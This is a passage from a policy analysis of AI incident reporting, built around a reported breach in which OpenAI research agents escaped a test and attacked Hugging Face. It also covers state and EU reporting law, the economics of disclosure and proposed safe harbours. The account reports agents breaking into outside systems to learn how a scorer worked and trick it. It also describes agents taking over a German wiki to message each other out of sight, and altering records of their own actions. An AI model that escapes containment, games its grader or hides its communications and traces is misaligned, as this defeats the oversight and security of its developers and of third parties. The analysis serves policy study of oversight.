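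The state might have learned of that escape from OpenAI's confidential summary of risks from internal use, if the company thought it worth including. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, and his claim can't be tested because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits.

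State attorneys general used their general powers instead. California's Rob Bonta announced an investigation, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August. An attorney general can subpoena internal records that SB 53's short report would leave out, but has to hear about the breach first.

### Was the breach reportable in the EU?

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the AI Act required OpenAI to report this breach but might not require it to report the next one. Both conclusions depend on which model was involved and how much harm it did.

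The Act's reporting duty applies to providers of models on the EU market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology firms, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, is a released product available in Europe. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the breach mainly to the other model, a research prototype that was "not intended for release". The case for a duty to report therefore depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part. Its role may be enough to trigger the duty, because the Act's definition covers harm that a system causes indirectly.

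Küsters takes the opposing view in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters reads the reporting duty in Article 55 as covering only marketed models. However, he attributes the breach to an unreleased model and doesn't discuss GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it. His argument would be much stronger for a future breach that involved only an unreleased model.

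Even then, the exemption might not protect OpenAI. It doesn't cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. A regulator could argue that the test became a real-world one as soon as the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that "real-world testing" means tests a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and that it had intended to keep this one inside.

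The harm must also be serious. Under the Act alone, it is debatable whether stolen code and 41 compromised servers amount to serious harm to property. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, is clearer because it expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI had until July 25 to report the breach, counting the Code's five days from July 20.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, but neither has published what it wrote. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an article on an obscure website, quotes a Commission official as saying on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI easily met the deadline.

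Two other OpenAI incidents show why the next one might go unreported. OpenAI filed no formal report about one of them, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

In the other incident, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the takeover. OpenAI reported it, though it may not have had to, because nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm. The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

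The Commission may end up relying on a different duty, the duty to assess risks. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Officially, it was only assessing the companies' replies to its questions. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Under that theory, the Commission wouldn't have to prove that any report was late or missing, but the companies would probably still argue that the research exemption protects them.

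### What could officials have learned beforehand?

Even complete and honest answers to ONCD's April questions would have come too early to reveal this breach. They were due on May 1, and OpenAI says the behaviour that led to the attack began that month.

ONCD could still have learned that such incidents happen. In May METR published a study of AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied their most capable in-house models and a good deal of confidential information for it. According to The Decoder, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from test environments. The companies could therefore have described some earlier cases if ONCD had asked about them in April, but none of its known questions covered them. METR is a nonprofit with no more legal power over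 the companies than ONCD had, but it got much better evidence because it asked about the models themselves.

The agencies finished the government's access framework in August, too late to cover the breach. But officials had taken an interest in one of the two models, GPT-5.6, before the breach. DW reported that OpenAI had delayed its launch at the US government's request. Tests of the model could have shown how well it hacked and perhaps that it sometimes ignored its limits, as it did twice in the British institute's July tests.

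But officials would probably never have received the research prototype, and they would have struggled to recreate the conditions of the attack. According to Forlini, METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. A government team that borrows a model for 30 days might run a few copies on separate tasks and see nothing similar.

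Access to a model also wouldn't have told officials that OpenAI's staff had seen a warning and let the test continue. Somebody had to ask the company. In August, Representative Casar asked OpenAI how often models had left their authorised environment. That question would have been far more useful in June, when a truthful answer would have included the late-May escape, though OpenAI could have declined to answer, as it largely did in August.

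### What outsiders found out, and what they didn't

Outsiders waited five weeks for a detailed account. Fortune (2026) reported that in July AI executives publicly demanded more information, and OpenAI promised a report but gave no date. OpenAI's report was eventually 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood's was 91. Both reports included information that a company might have preferred to keep private. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when their proper tools didn't work.

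METR and Redwood, the outside investigators, found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most early accounts, including Arnold and Llerena's, said the agents were trying to steal the test answers, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce answers. They could establish this only because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. California's incident form has no space for such evidence, and the EU's template, though much fuller, relies on the company to analyse the cause.

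The inquiry also covered only what OpenAI agreed to. Three people spent a total of six days at the company's offices and focused on July 7 to 13, according to a METR statement that the research blog beSpacific (2026) reposted. Their terms excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators said they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

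Arnold and Llerena had listed the questions that a good incident report should answer, including how long detection took. OpenAI's report shows that the company did not learn until July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That was a week after the attack's peak ended and four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach.

Their question about earlier warnings has only a partial answer. OpenAI disclosed the warning signs from May and June and conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". No outsider has been able to examine why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27, or what managers knew by then. OpenAI's report also omitted its agents' takeover of the German wiki that spring, which the company confirmed ten days after publishing the report.

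Outsiders know least about the current safeguards. OpenAI says it now isolates its test models better and monitors their reasoning and actions more closely, but the investigators had agreed not to assess its fixes. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Without them, it is hard to tell how strongly the test pushed the models towards cheating, and so how likely similar behaviour is in ordinary use.

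### Which repairs would have helped?

In September GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, used the breach to argue for seven changes to reporting rules.

| GovAI's proposal | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the late-May escape, about six weeks before the attack |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The rules would have applied to the research prototype |
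| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI would have had less control over what investigators could examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI several days sooner |
| Specify which data developers must keep | State attorneys general would not have had to rely on letters asking OpenAI to preserve its records |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI might have been readier to disclose the May and June warnings |
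| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Somebody other than OpenAI would have checked its new monitoring |

The case most supports the first two proposals, which work best together. A near-miss rule limited to released models would not have covered the model mainly responsible. A rule that covered internal models but applied only after harm occurred would have produced a report only after July 20, when OpenAI was about to disclose the breach publicly anyway. With both changes, a regulator could have learned in late May or early June that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet without permission. That might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff had the same information and carried on. But a regulator could have asked what the company was doing about it, and the June 27 alert would then have been harder to dismiss.

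There seem to have been many escapes, which lends some support to the Frontier Model Forum's objection that broad reporting triggers would overwhelm officials. But the voluntary channel the Forum prefers for near misses had been running for more than a year, and OpenAI was a member. Nobody has said publicly that OpenAI warned the other members in May.

A narrower trigger would answer much of the objection. Developers could be required to report promptly only when a model reaches the open internet or another organisation's systems without permission. That would have covered the late-May escape, but not the June 27 alert, which concerned movement inside OpenAI's own network. Less serious cases could go into periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena recommend these for many events and would let companies combine and anonymise some of the information.

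The Forum also cautions that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must explain the cause before they understand it. OpenAI's behaviour suggests that reporting in two stages could help. It gave a brief account the day after it discovered its role and a full one five weeks later. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar process, with a simple notice first and a thorough report once the company has contained the problem.

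Independent investigation also has strong support, because METR and Redwood overturned the common account of the agents' motive within six days on site. They had to leave some questions alone, which is a good reason for a regulator, rather than the developer, to set the terms. The case for keeping data is similarly strong, since agents had altered some records of their own actions and investigators could do their work only because enough of the originals survived.

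Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which spent several days dealing with an attacker it couldn't identify. Tracing would have been less useful to a regulator, since OpenAI came forward soon after learning that its agents were responsible. The breach is also a reason for outside checks on developers' repairs, because OpenAI is still the only one assessing its own repairs.

The case provides the least evidence about safe harbours. OpenAI disclosed the breach without one, but Hugging Face had already published its account and called in law enforcement, so staying silent would have been risky. The May and June warnings, which no outsider knew about, stayed private until August. A safe harbour might have led OpenAI to disclose them earlier, but its staff may not have thought them important enough to report.

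OpenAI has since asked California to widen SB 53, but it proposes a narrow definition of a serious incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would clearly include the attack on Hugging Face. It probably wouldn't include the takeover of the German wiki, where the agents stole nothing, or Anthropic's stray visa applications. It might not include the late-May escape either, unless officials read "could" broadly enough to cover any capable model that reaches the internet.

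## Why do developers disclose or hold back?

Developers tend to disclose when outsiders would otherwise assume the worst. They hold back when an answer could bring a lawsuit, expose a trade secret or stop them from selling a model. US law removes some of these risks for a company that reports a software flaw, but probably not for one that describes how well its model can hack. Companies also have to guess how the government will react to what they disclose. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, although the warning that prompted this came from Amazon.

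### Why silence can look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper that helps explain why a company might volunteer even unflattering facts. Grossman wrote about warranties and product quality, and Milgrom about a salesman trying to persuade a buyer. In both papers the seller can withhold facts but can't lie, and buyers know the seller has them. A sensible buyer therefore treats silence as a bad sign.

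Suppose five developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents last year. Each can prove its number and wants outsiders to think the number is low. Outsiders assume that every silent developer had the average number for the silent group.

| Incidents at the companies still silent | What outsiders assume about each | Who gains by speaking up |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | The companies with 0 and 1 |
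| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | The company with 2 |
| 3, 4 | 3.5 | The company with 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Nobody |

The last company can stay silent, but outsiders can work out its number anyway.

Disclosure stops earlier if it harms the company, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose that publishing its number hurts a company as much as 1.25 extra incidents would. The company with no incidents still publishes, because 1.25 is better than the assumed 2. The other four then average 2.5, so the company with one incident publishes too, at 2.25. The remaining three average 3. The company with two incidents would end up at 3.25 if it published, so it stays silent, as do the two with worse records.

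In a 1985 paper, Ronald Dye considered companies that may have no information to disclose and can't prove that they have none. Suppose there are ten developers, two each with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents, and only one in each pair has searched its logs. As before, disclosure is free. The developers that found 0, 1 or 2 incidents disclose their results. The silent ones are the five that never searched, with ten incidents between them, and the two that found 3 and 4. These seven average 17/7, or about 2.4 incidents, so the two with bad results look better if they stay silent, because outsiders can't tell them from those that never searched.

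This worry is realistic because Anthropic's April break-in went unnoticed for about three months. A developer that suspects a search of its logs would turn up something bad also has little reason to search them, because doing so creates records that a court could order it to hand over.

### Why the model fits a questionnaire badly

The economists' argument depends above all on outsiders being able to verify the answers. ONCD had no way to check what companies told it in April. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, but a developer can honestly report two incidents by defining "incident" narrowly, while a more open rival reports thirty. A careful company gains little by replying if a careless one can give the same reassuring answer.

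The model also requires that outsiders can see who stayed silent. ONCD published neither the recipients' names nor their replies, so customers and investors couldn't think worse of a company for ignoring the request. Representative Casar's letters fit the model much better because anyone could read them and see which questions OpenAI and Anthropic had left unanswered. Still, both companies evidently preferred public criticism to giving a count of escapes, or had no count to give.

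The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. A high score for hacking skill may attract customers who want to find flaws in their own software, while officials may see the same score as a reason to restrict the AI model. Incident counts are also ambiguous, because a developer with excellent monitoring may find many incidents that a careless competitor would miss.

### What an honest answer can cost

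A full answer about a model's hacking skill might reveal how the company trained it or when it expects to finish the next one. To protect these secrets, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest giving different information to different recipients. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all learn about risks, incidents and safeguards, but only governments would receive details of training and planned uses. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal reflects some knowledge of what a developer might accept. The paper concedes that the categories overlap, since a technique that makes a model safer can also be commercially valuable.

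A developer's answers can also be used against it in court. If a developer tells officials in May that its agents have reached the internet without permission, and the agents break into another company in July, the victim's lawyers can use the May answer to argue that the developer knew about the danger. In most US courts, a company that gives the government a confidential legal analysis can no longer withhold it from opponents in private lawsuits.

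Public-records requests create a similar risk. The government has so far withheld all 30 records that Protect Democracy sought about the testing framework, but a court could order it to release some. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information, but the agency first decides what to withhold, and a company that disagrees may have to go to court.

Competitors that discuss a dangerous capability must also consider antitrust law, especially if they agree to postpone a product. A June amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would protect companies that jointly delay or limit some AI work because of a security risk, provided they first notify the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in writing.

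Unlike other reasons for holding back, the danger of helping attackers also affects a company's customers. A company can fix a weakness before describing it, but officials then learn about it too late to protect anyone before the fix.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces several of these costs, but only for two kinds of information. U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describes a "cyber threat indicator" as information needed to describe or identify, for example, a security flaw, a way of exploiting one, or the harm an incident caused. A "defensive measure" detects, prevents or reduces a threat, as a patch does. A company must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose and remove personal details that it knows are irrelevant. It then gets four main protections:

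- Nobody can sue it for sharing the information, although a victim can still sue over the incident itself (U.S. Code).
- Companies can exchange the information with one another without violating antitrust law.
- The information is exempt from public-records laws, and the company keeps its trade-secret rights and legal privileges.
- Governments can't use the information to regulate or punish the company's lawful activities, though it can inform new cybersecurity rules.

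A company is normally protected against lawsuits only if it sends the information through a Department of Homeland Security system, by email, web form or automated feed. An answer emailed to ONCD would probably not qualify. The president can designate another agency to run a second system after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but the U.S. Code excludes the Pentagon and the NSA. The Treasury's clearinghouse could qualify if the president designated it.

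The word "lawful" also matters because prosecutors can use shared information to pursue several crimes, including violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If a developer reported that its own model had broken into a computer system, it would be giving prosecutors evidence.

Nothing in the Act lets officials demand information, and a company that declines to share faces no liability under it (U.S. Code).

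The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but only until December 11. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, and Congress prevented another lapse in September by adding a short extension to a funding bill (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). They hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*,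 2026).

A second scheme, the protected critical infrastructure information programme, has no expiry date. Congress created it in 2002, and CISA runs it. A company can volunteer non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure and ask for protection. If the programme accepts the submission, the information is exempt from public-records laws, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. The company's opponents in a lawsuit can still use the same facts if they obtain them elsewhere.

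### Do answers about a model's abilities qualify?

Congress wrote both laws before AI models could write exploits, and neither mentions a model's capabilities. Their definitions fit some of the likely answers better than others.

| What the developer tells officials | 2015 Act | Critical infrastructure programme |
|---|---|---|
| An unpatched flaw that its model found | Yes | If the flaw threatens critical infrastructure |
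| How an escaped model broke into another company | Mostly | If the victim runs critical infrastructure |
| A way round its own model's safeguards | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Which of its systems it can't operate without | Mostly no | Probably, if they count as critical infrastructure |
| How often its model writes a working exploit | Probably not | Doubtful |
| When it will finish training its next model | No | No |

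The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) includes the examples of a software publisher reporting a flaw in its own product and a researcher reporting a way into an industrial control system.

A test score is much harder to fit into the definition. It describes what a model could do to many systems, but isn't needed to identify any particular flaw or attack. The law also defines a cybersecurity threat as an action, and an ability that nobody has used is not an action. This weakens the argument a developer's lawyer might make that the score fits the definition's catch-all category, an "attribute of a cybersecurity threat".

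Sharing information outside the definitions is still legal, as the two departments point out, and other laws may protect it. But after Mythos, governments most wanted information about the models themselves, for which the 2015 Act gives developers the least protection. A company might therefore hesitate to describe a model even if it could safely report the flaws the model found.

### Did Anthropic suffer for disclosing?

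Developers might also fear that the government will use their answers against them. The obvious example is the export directive of June 12, 2026, although its details don't suggest that the government simply punished a company for being honest.

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day.

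At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Amazon may have been answering a government request, since Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said officials had asked the company for feedback on the new model. If so, the government requested information from a customer and investor instead of the developer. Fortune also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same weakness.

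Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The formal letter, which barred access by foreign nationals, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Because the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone that night.

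Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and said the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company later tested less capable models, including some from competitors, and that these found the same software flaws. Every model tested could also reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report, according to the same document. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was disproportionate. More than 100 security experts asked officials to lift the controls, according to Ortutay's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). A source familiar with the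 government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

Anthropic's disclosures about itself were not the immediate trigger. Keeping quiet about the weakness would not have helped, because Amazon found it within days of the launch. Earlier disclosures did not protect the company either. A source close to Anthropic said it had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected.

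One earlier disclosure may have made matters worse. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the additions included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The news damaged trust, and the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched. Officials may have objected more to the additions, and to learning about them late, than to the disclosure. Telling them before adding the partners would probably have been safer.

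Other developers still have good reason to be nervous, because a company that finds a weakness in its own model can't predict whether officials will consider it routine or order the model offline within hours. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a common scale for such weaknesses. It would score each weakness on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If the government accepted the scale, developers could report minor weaknesses with less fear, but officials might not trust a scale that the companies wrote.

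The US lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's advanced models on June 30. In a letter seen by Reuters, the commerce secretary said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report any malicious activity to the government. He could reimpose the restrictions if it did not (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic therefore took on something like a reporting duty months before the Super Intelligence Force called notification "not optional". The duty seems to cover misuse by people, so it may not have applied to the visa applications that Anthropic's own model filed by mistake.

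### What developers gain by disclosing

Anthropic got its models back, which was worth far more to it than public praise for openness. It also promised more than the commerce secretary's letter listed: to notify officials of significant weaknesses, share its intelligence about attackers with them before publishing it, and set aside computing power for government testing.

Access to other companies' information is a gentler incentive. Kolt and colleagues propose a scheme in which only developers that contribute safety information receive any from the others. This stops a company from learning about others' failures while hiding its own. The scheme works best when companies have roughly equal amounts to share, since a leading developer might give away much more than it gets back.

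A developer that talks to officials can also influence the rules. Anthropic said it had worked with ONCD, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and others as they developed the approach in the June 2 executive order. Officials who rely on a few companies to explain the technology will tend to see its risks as those companies do. In October 2025, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to get regulations that suited it. This influence had limits, as the export directive showed ten days after the order.

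Reputation matters most when someone else is likely to reveal the incident. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government testers as well as from developers. Anthropic searched its test records and disclosed its models' break-ins only after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. This roughly fits the model of five companies, in which one company's disclosure makes silence look worse for the rest. But OpenAI's news may simply have made Anthropic realise that its own models could have escaped.

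Developers could also report anonymously, or pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually by taking part in good faith. Both ideas appear in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of the Kolt paper by the think tank IAPS. Anonymity would be hard to maintain among so few companies, since a description of the model might identify its maker.

### The November offer to limit liability

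In November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force reportedly took a more generous approach than in its October warning. At a closed White House meeting, officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The officials thought existing enforcement standards might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

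The White House does not appear to have published this advice. The account comes from Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the software company's website. It relies on an unnamed official and dates the meeting to November 14, a Saturday, but also calls it a Thursday meeting. The report may well be accurate, but a developer's lawyers couldn't safely rely on it until an agency adopted the policy in writing.

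Even then, the protection would be limited. The Force can advise agencies but can't change the laws they enforce, and an agency that promises leniency may later withdraw the promise. The policy as described would not stop lawsuits from victims or shareholders, investigations by state attorneys general, or fines from the European Commission. It might not prevent another export directive either, since the Commerce Department could call it a security measure rather than a penalty.

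Critics of safe harbours worry that they excuse negligence. If reporting the Hugging Face attack had guaranteed OpenAI immunity, the company would have had less reason to take the next alert more seriously than the one in June. A careless company could also have skipped the monitoring that its careful competitors paid for and still gained immunity by reporting promptly.

Congress partly addressed this problem in CIRCIA, the critical infrastructure reporting law, whose final rule is still pending. According to an unofficial copy on CustomsMobile, reports filed under the law will be exempt from public-records requests, and filing one won't waive a company's trade-secret protection or legal privileges. Nobody will be able to sue a company for filing a report or use the report as evidence in court, but a victim will still be able to sue over the incident using other evidence, such as the company's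 logs.

A safe harbour can also exclude the worst conduct. The US aviation reporting programme spares pilots a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days, but not for a crime or a deliberate violation. An AI version could exclude companies that knowingly ignored an alert or reported late. IAPS lists penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting alongside safe harbours, so a company couldn't gain protection by submitting a misleading account.

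These limits answer most of the objection, though victims could still be unable to use a helpful document. That is hardest to justify after a serious attack, when the developer might have had to admit its role anyway. The case for protection is much stronger for near misses, which have no victims and which outsiders may never discover.

A safe harbour would still not persuade every company to disclose. If it cut the burden of disclosure in the earlier example from 1.25 incidents to 0.75, the company with two incidents would disclose them, but those with three and four would stay silent. To learn about their incidents, a government would need to penalise companies for not disclosing or have someone else check their logs.

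## How well do voluntary requests and mandatory reports work?

No study appears to have shown that either approach reduces the cyber harm done by AI models. The best evidence comes from US laws that make companies disclose thefts of personal data. Where states also required companies to tell a regulator, reports of identity theft fell by roughly a tenth. Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. A confidential aviation scheme has received more than two million reports, but few railway companies joined a scheme modelled on it. The US government's automated programme for sharing cyber threats lost about two thirds of its members in four years.

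### What would count as success

A reporting system can have four useful effects: the government gets more information, the information is better, developers repair flaws faster, and fewer people come to harm. Each can happen without the next. Suppose a new rule raises the number of incident reports from 10 a year to 20. If the extra ten are vague, officials have learned little. If they are detailed but nobody reads them for three months, repairs are no faster. And if developers repair the flaws sooner but attackers switch to other flaws, the harm stays the same.

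The number of reported incidents can be a misleading measure of how many occur. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, point out that many companies disclose breaches only when a law requires it, so the recorded number rises even if the real number falls. Suppose companies suffer 100 breaches a year and disclose 20. If a new law cuts breaches to 80 and makes companies disclose 60 of them, the recorded number triples even though the real number has fallen by a fifth. A jump in reported AI incidents in 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect, would be just as hard to interpret.

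### What AI developers have disclosed

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies signed later. The companies promised, among other things, to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests. They searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had passed. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every test. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

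On average, companies passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test on sharing non-public information with the government, both because of their 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies passed an easier test, on joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to the institute's consortium. The researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the consortium.

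The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each passed at most two of the three tests, so the average could not exceed 21%.

These scores measure what companies published, so a developer that briefed officials privately could still fail the test on sharing information with government. They also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because Wang and colleagues did not score behaviour before July 2023 or include companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices were simply closer to the commitments.

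In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, looked for developers' public frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. It also looked for promises to notify a government when a model becomes dangerous, and found none from Meta, OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic had promised to tell a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the second level on the company's own scale. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to share relevant information" if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety.

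Anthropic's promise would have required it to tell officials that a model was dangerous, but not that one had escaped from a test. The Future of Life Institute also lists legal reporting duties for the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, though these mainly cover unlawful content rather than hacking. The institute searched only public documents and companies' survey answers, so it may have missed developers' private procedures, and it did so before California's reporting duty began.

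There is even less evidence about the binding rules. California does not appear to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. Its Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed by January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Outsiders can't easily count the reports themselves, because individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. If the annual report lists no incidents, that could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers ignored the law, or that the reporting threshold is too high. The Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, so the last explanation is plausible.

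In the EU, OpenAI's report about its agents' takeover of a German wiki is publicly known. Even a full count of such reports would not show what share of incidents developers report, because nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents occurred.

There is also little evidence about how well voluntary requests work. ONCD published nothing about the answers to its April questions, and the OECD didn't verify the replies to the Hiroshima questionnaire. METR had the clearest success with its May study. Judging by that study, developers will sometimes disclose unflattering facts, though the four involved had chosen to take part.

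Developers had channels to officials and to one another well before Mythos, but Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress that policymakers' awareness of the trend in AI's cyber skills had been "relatively low". He wanted to strengthen the existing channels rather than create new ones. His testimony could equally support creating new ones, since officials were unprepared despite the existing channels. But much of the evidence he cited for the trend was public, including academic tests and a government hacking competition. Officials may have lacked the time or expertise to follow it, and a reporting law would not fix that.

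### The federal programme for sharing cyber threats

The longest official record of voluntary sharing of cyber threat information comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, which CISA created in 2016 under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Participants' computers exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a server that hackers use, and ways to block the attack. The programme is free, and companies can leave at any time. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit of the programme by the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

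| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

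Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of information shared seems to have recovered, but most of the increase in 2024 came from one cybersecurity company that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. The fall in 2022 happened mainly because one federal participant that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped contributing. The yearly totals therefore depend more on one or two large contributors than on how willing organisations were to share.

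Participants can also share a large volume of information that is of little use. An earlier audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that participation rose in 2019 and 2020, but that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. For the 2025 audit, the office asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied, all of them private organisations. The ten found the programme useful, but organisations that had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

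The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was more positive about the law itself. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015* says that organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information before the act, which led to tools for doing so. That is a real effect, but only the first of the four. Neither body's figures show that participants repaired flaws faster or suffered fewer attacks.

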